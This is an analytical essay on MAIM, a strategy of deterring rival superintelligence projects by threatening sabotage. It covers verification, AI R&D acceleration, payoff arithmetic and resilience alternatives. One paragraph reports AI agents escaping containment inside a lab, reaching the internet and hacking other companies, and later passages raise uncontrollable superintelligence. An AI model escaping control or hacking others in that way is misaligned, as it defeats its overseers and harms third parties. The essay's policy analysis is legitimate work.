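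Hendrycks and Khoja have a better answer to the circularity charge. They think deterrence can start from what each state can do alone and grow into a system of international verification. Spies would supply the first warnings, which would support a rough threat. That threat would win inspections, which would allow more precise threats. This isn't circular if spying is good enough at the start, and they consider most labs' security remarkably lax. A state could also threaten to act if a rival refuses inspections, since satellites can find a large datacenter and a refusal to let inspectors in is obvious. Hendrycks and Khoja lean toward this approach when they say that a rival that hardens its projects and dismisses demands for transparency has confirmed its belligerence.

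States also turn inspectors away for ordinary reasons, such as protecting military secrets, and threatening every datacenter that is closed to inspectors comes close to the blackmail MIRI described. The charge therefore has some merit, but it is not decisive.

 MAIM can reach inspections without already having them, but only by way of a period in which states threaten one another on poor information.

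### Whether "fully autonomous" still marks a line

*Superintelligence Strategy* distinguished a recursion from "current AI-assisted AI R&D", but by late 2026 that distinction had become much harder to apply. A team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. This supports Arnold's first worry, since a rival who tracked only Anthropic's training compute would have missed the change.

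METR's evaluators had access to confidential evidence that a foreign government could hardly expect to see, but they report in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain too. Anthropic also kept most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative out of the published version, to avoid helping competitors. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and Anthropic may have had the same jump a year later.

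Anthropic has published its own threshold, which is crossed when AI makes overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much. In a filing for investors, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) similarly finds it plausible that models from July had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Since a developer and its invited reviewers can disagree about whether a published threshold has been crossed, two hostile governments will probably disagree about an unpublished one.

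Full autonomy may also be the wrong thing to look for. In May 2026 METR criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking how much AI could accelerate research before automating it completely. A lab might get most of the speed of a recursion while a few people still approve each step, and so stay within a limit set at full autonomy. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that full automation is closer than he had thought, but that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow what follows. That would help MAIM by giving rivals longer to respond.

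A numerical measure might make a better line. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

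Outsiders also disagree about what this means. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw suspects that OpenAI fixed long-standing problems with pretraining and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers noted in December that two broader indices of capability show no matching break, and suggested that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

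Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), Anthropic's response, publishes the company's loss curve and discusses the measure's drawbacks. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit on loss would be easy to communicate, but a rival could check compliance only with the developer's help. So far the proposal applies to companies, not governments.

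### Inspections and talks

Most progress on verification has been theoretical. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares mutual observation to the Treaty on Open Skies, under which unarmed aircraft flew over other countries to show that nobody was hiding missile deployments. An aircraft can photograph a missile, but a datacenter looks much the same from above whether it is serving a chatbot or running autonomous AI research, so inspectors would have to establish what the chips are doing.

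Scher and colleagues would begin by locating the chips, using supply records, electricity consumption, intelligence and whistleblowers. Inspectors would then check whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. They would need continuing physical access until engineers had developed tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips. These checks would help a good deal to verify a ban on large training runs, but would help less to detect a breach of MAIM's red line, because AIs that do research are existing models being run, and the chips running them might look like chips serving customers.

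Diplomacy has moved further than the critics writing in 2025 had reason to expect. After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, refers only to artificial intelligence (*Urgent*, 2026). Berkowitz adds that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

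A communication channel between rival governments could prevent some mistakes. One government could explain that an alarming datacenter serves consumers, or ask whether a sudden failure was sabotage. But each would have to trust what the other said, so the channel would be more useful for communicating red lines than for checking whether they had been crossed.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Bessent also described the understanding as separate from the two countries' competition over AI (Faisal,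 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). On that description, it covers how armed forces use AI, so a company could hand all of its research to AIs without breaching it.

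## Whether sabotage would deter, and whether it would stay limited

Suppose a government correctly identifies a rival's recursion and threatens to sabotage it. In a RAND commentary dated 13 March 2025, Rehman and colleagues doubted that the threat would persuade the rival to stop. They argued that the rival would lose its AI programme by stopping and would lose much the same thing in a successful attack, so it might as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails.

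### What the threat has to outweigh

This objection depends on what the threatened state has to give up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that dominance is worth 100 to a state, its AI programme is worth 10, and sabotage succeeds 90% of the time. A state that races has a 10% chance of gaining 100 and a 90% chance of losing 10, an expected gain of 1. If halting also means losing 10, racing is better by 11. More reliable sabotage would narrow this gap but never reverse it, because the worst result of racing is no worse than halting.

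Punishment, such as a threat to assets unrelated to AI, could make racing the worse choice. But only a state that races and fails would be punished, because a state that has achieved dominance can no longer be threatened. If sabotage works 90 percent of the time, racing is better by 11, so the punishment must exceed 11 divided by 0.9, or about 12. If sabotage works only half the time, racing is better by 55, and the punishment must exceed 110, which is more than dominance is worth.

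MAIM does not require a state to give up all of its AI, though. If the state has to forgo only a recursion, and loses 2 by doing so, sabotage alone deters it once the success rate passes about 93%. In general, if a state gains V from dominance, loses L if its programme is destroyed and loses h through restraint, sabotage alone deters it when the chance that sabotage succeeds exceeds (V + h)/(V + L). In the last row of the table, restraint brings a reward, so h is negative.

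| What restraint means for the state | Success rate at which sabotage alone deters | Punishment needed at 90% success | Punishment needed at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing the whole programme (−10) | Never | More than 12 | More than 110 |
| Giving up only recursion (−2) | Above 93% | More than 3 | More than 94 |
| A share in jointly developed AI (+30) | Above 64% | None | More than 30 |

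The RAND objection is decisive against a demand to stop all AI development but much weaker against a narrow demand. Even a narrow demand requires very reliable sabotage unless the state facing it gets something in return. MIRI likewise recommends research into combining threats with inducements and credible promises to share benefits. The joint recursion at the end of *Superintelligence Strategy* could be such an inducement, but a government can't rely much on a share of the benefits that nobody has specified.

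Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, suggests an unusual way to address the problem that a winner escapes punishment. States would agree publicly that anyone who breaks an AI agreement should lose more than they gained from the breach, and a future superintelligence would take this as guidance on how to remedy the breach that created it. This seems a weak basis for deterrence, because a government would have to believe that its own superintelligence might penalise it.

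### Whether sabotage can stop a project

Four of MIRI's seven conditions for deterrence concern the threat itself. The state making the threat must be able and willing to carry it out, the threatened harm must outweigh what the target would gain, and the target must weigh harm against gain when it decides what to do. MIRI most doubts that the state could carry out the threat. A developer whose training run goes wrong can return to an earlier saved version of the model. The hardware also varies and has many operators, so someone would probably notice an attack before it reached every machine. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached.

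MIRI's essay also draws on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which people play out an AI race. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. The author had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development in a game, though he calls the sample limited. The results depend on players' choices and the games' rules, so they are weak evidence about sabotage of real datacenters.

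Defenders of MAIM and their critics seem to be counting different targets. Mazarr says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related sites without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja point to a few huge datacenters and to chip supply chains so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Interrupting one project should take far fewer attacks than preventing a country from ever starting another. But if the victim can rebuild, the saboteur has to keep succeeding. If each attack has a 90% chance of working, the chance that three in a row all work is only about 73%, well below the 93% in the example.

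If sabotage only delays a project, MIRI expects the threat to grow to include attacks on assets unrelated to AI, or general hostilities. MAIM would then depend on punishment rather than denial, which is usually the more stable form of deterrence. The table shows the same shift, with the punishment needed rising steeply as sabotage becomes less reliable.

Leaders may be more cautious than expected values suggest. Few governments would accept a 90% chance of losing an enormous investment for an average gain of 1, and MIRI grants that risk aversion could make MAIM work better than the arithmetic implies. It also notes that fear or ambition might lead them to take more risks, and that a government may let private companies continue for fear of hurting its chance of winning.

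The chance that sabotage succeeds also depends on security at the companies, which Hendrycks and Khoja called lax in 2025. The conspicuous failures of 2026 involved AIs escaping rather than spies breaking in. According to Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May and reached the internet, and by July they were hacking other companies. OpenAI gave only a partial account, at the end of July. This is indirect evidence, but a company that cannot contain its own software is probably not well prepared for a foreign intelligence service. Yudkowsky and colleagues also report that by March Anthropic had a model, Mythos, that could hack at the level of a nation state. Such models help attackers find weaknesses and defenders fix them, so the vulnerability that MAIM relies on could grow or shrink quickly.

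### Deterring the saboteur

Wildeford and Delaney argue that the threat of retaliation can deter a government from sabotaging a rival's AI project, even if it has the means to stop it. By their account, the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war, and a missile strike on a datacenter would be even more dangerous than a cyberattack.

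Hendrycks and Khoja cite American threats of a nuclear response to cyberattacks as proof that deterrence can work without a precise red line. This example is awkward for them, because if such threats have helped to protect the power grid, they may also protect the datacenters it supplies from sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that a rival fears subjugation much more than it wants a blackout, so it would take greater risks to stop a superintelligence. That answer is reasonable, but it means that the upper rungs of the escalation ladder are credible only if leaders will risk nuclear war over AI.

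Covert attacks are harder to deter. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the editors draw on Mueller's chapter to note that a state will struggle to credibly threaten retaliation for limited or deniable attacks. Those attacks are also the least likely to end a project. A saboteur can therefore start with them at fairly little risk, but will have to escalate to attacks that carry a serious threat of retaliation if the target keeps rebuilding.

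Rehman and colleagues expected both sides to watch each other with near-paranoid intensity, producing what they called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mueller, one of the three, later wrote that there is strong historical evidence against wars starting by accident. That evidence is somewhat reassuring about the risk of a computer fault setting off a war, but less so about the risk of a leader deliberately attacking after misjudging a rival's progress. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that the victim may see a limited attack as a much larger one.

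In MIRI's exercises, sabotage mostly stayed secret and limited. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a game about the AI race in which governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader. The game's developers say this concern has grown over time. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents a RAND model of the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting even though both would gain from cooperation. The countries grow fastest if they cooperate, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Superweapons, repeated rounds and the option of a preemptive strike make matters worse. Adding cumulative dangers that both countries share, such as misaligned AI, could create conditions for cooperation.

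Constant low-level sabotage is an outcome between the stable deterrence that *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes and the war that its critics fear. States would regularly carry out their threats of sabotage, so the threats would have failed as a deterrent, but the sabotage would still slow AI development.

### The authors' replies

Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race to superintelligence. In their view, states would have reason to attack one another's projects even if nobody had named MAIM. They add that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

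This would be a complete answer if MAIM were only a forecast. But *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends that governments announce the threat, expand their capacity for cyberattack and leave datacenters unfortified, all of which make sabotage easier to choose in a crisis. Publicity about powerful AI can also strengthen the motive to attack. A RAND paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines what pushes states towards such attacks. In *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) reads it as finding that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. He sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because explaining how much AI could change the world may itself raise the risk of war.

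Delaney's policy options have the same problem. For those who prefer MAIM to an American race, he suggests making China more worried about superintelligence and drawing up contingency plans for halting a rival's project. Both would make MAIM more credible by making sabotage more likely. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the US government run a simulation of how and at what point it might act to halt Chinese work on AGI. The simulation might show officials that an attack would not work, or it might give them a plan they would not otherwise have had.

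So the first reply holds for the motive to sabotage, much of which the race would create anyway, but only partly for the means. MAIM makes things safer overall only if clear escalation ladders and better communication prevent more attacks than preparation and publicity encourage. Nobody has evidence on this yet. MIRI asks why states have not already gone beyond export controls to threaten or sabotage one another's projects, and Mazarr sees neither government thinking in MAIM's terms so far. If he is right, publicity could still encourage a good deal of sabotage.

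Rehman and colleagues also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this confuses self-defence with aggression, because the state seeking total dominance is the one acting unilaterally and coercing others. Their reply is convincing if a government really is running a recursion to dominate everyone else, but less so if the target is a company building a commercial product or a harmless datacenter that analysts have misread. If monitoring were as imperfect as in the earlier example, there would be many such targets, and their owners would reasonably see themselves as victims.

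Hendrycks and Khoja answer the objection that a determined state will race anyway by arguing that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. Escalating interference would show how seriously other states took the race, and tying the heaviest threats to recursion might also steer the racing state towards less risky methods. This is the most practical of their replies, because a slower race leaves more time to negotiate and to make AI safer. But it sets a lower standard for MAIM than the original claim that no power would dare attempt a bid for dominance. Delay is also worth less if both sides spend it racing, as they did in MIRI's exercises.

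Finally, they say that a state that hardens its projects must divert resources from research, and that it reveals its intentions if it also refuses transparency. Hardening does divert resources, but it is a clear signal of intent only if peaceful states leave their datacenters exposed. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself recommends some security for companies, and the escapes of 2026 gave them another reason to tighten it.

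### Delaney's estimate

Delaney later put numbers on the argument, taking the United States as the leader in AI and China as the potential saboteur. The numbers are his personal judgements, and he breaks the argument into three premises:

- China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. This means that the Communist Party would lose power or China would cease to be a great power. He puts this at about 70%.
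- If China expects that, it will carry out maiming attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. He puts this at about 60%.
- If both of those hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a third world war. He puts this at about 60% too.

Multiplying the three gives about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months.

The first figure depends on whether Chinese leaders take superintelligence seriously. Delaney thinks influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's methods will lead to superintelligence, but he expects China's awareness to grow. The warnings from Chinese officials that Gunitsky reported are some evidence of this, although the concern they express is much milder than a fear of total disempowerment.

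On the second premise, Delaney notes that China might copy or steal American models instead of attacking, though a shortage of chips could leave it behind even then. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller argues that China might also hold back because its leaders may doubt Washington's ability to control and use an AGI built by a private American lab. On the third premise, Delaney argues that China would provoke the United States if it sabotaged American AI while racing ahead itself. He thinks a China frightened enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI too, making it easier for Washington to settle.

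Delaney's 25% is the chance that China attacks effectively and the United States then gives way, which is an odd fit for what the figure is meant to measure. It leaves out the best outcome for MAIM, in which the threat alone makes the United States hold back and China never attacks. The second premise also already includes a six-month delay, so on his own figures the chance of one is 70% of 60%, or 42%, whether or not the United States backs down. The other 17% is the chance that China attacks effectively and the United States doesn't give way, which is where the danger of escalation is greatest. That is a large risk for a strategy meant to preserve peace, even if many of those cases would stop short of war.

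### Resilience instead of vulnerability

The main alternatives would make AI projects harder to attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes a Resilient Equilibrium, which begins with the United States and China formally committing not to preempt each other's AI progress. The United States would also gather as much intelligence as possible on foreign AI programmes, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and prepare society for AI-related shocks. It would disperse, conceal and defend its AI infrastructure so that nobody could hope to cripple it with one strike. Mazarr hopes this resilience would keep the peace as guaranteed retaliation did in the Cold War.

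His plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country could dominate the rest. The faster progress that evaluators measured at leading companies in late 2026 weakens that assumption, though a doubled pace is still compatible with gradual change. The plan's reliance on both concealment and good intelligence also creates a conflict. If both countries conceal their projects, neither will have good intelligence about the other, and promises of restraint will be harder to believe.

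Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose something similar in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, which RAND published in April. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. Under AGI Rideout, the United States would make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep options open for later leaders, rather than to win the race or slow it. A government could adopt most of it without China's agreement, which is an advantage over both MAIM and Mazarr's commitments.

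Wildeford and Delaney describe a more confrontational option, in which the United States would harden its AI projects, hide their progress and commit in advance to massive retaliation against any maiming attack. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines, and it would preserve the chance of a decisive American victory. The defender of MAIM who commented under their article called it plausible but destabilizing. It would also be the hardest option to distinguish from a bid for dominance, since a state seeking dominance would take the same steps.

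All three alternatives make sabotage less likely to succeed, which makes racing more attractive in the payoff example. This matters less if Mazarr is right that no country can leap far ahead. But it matters a great deal if a recursion could produce a superintelligence that its builders cannot control, because the same defences would protect a reckless project from rivals trying to stop it.
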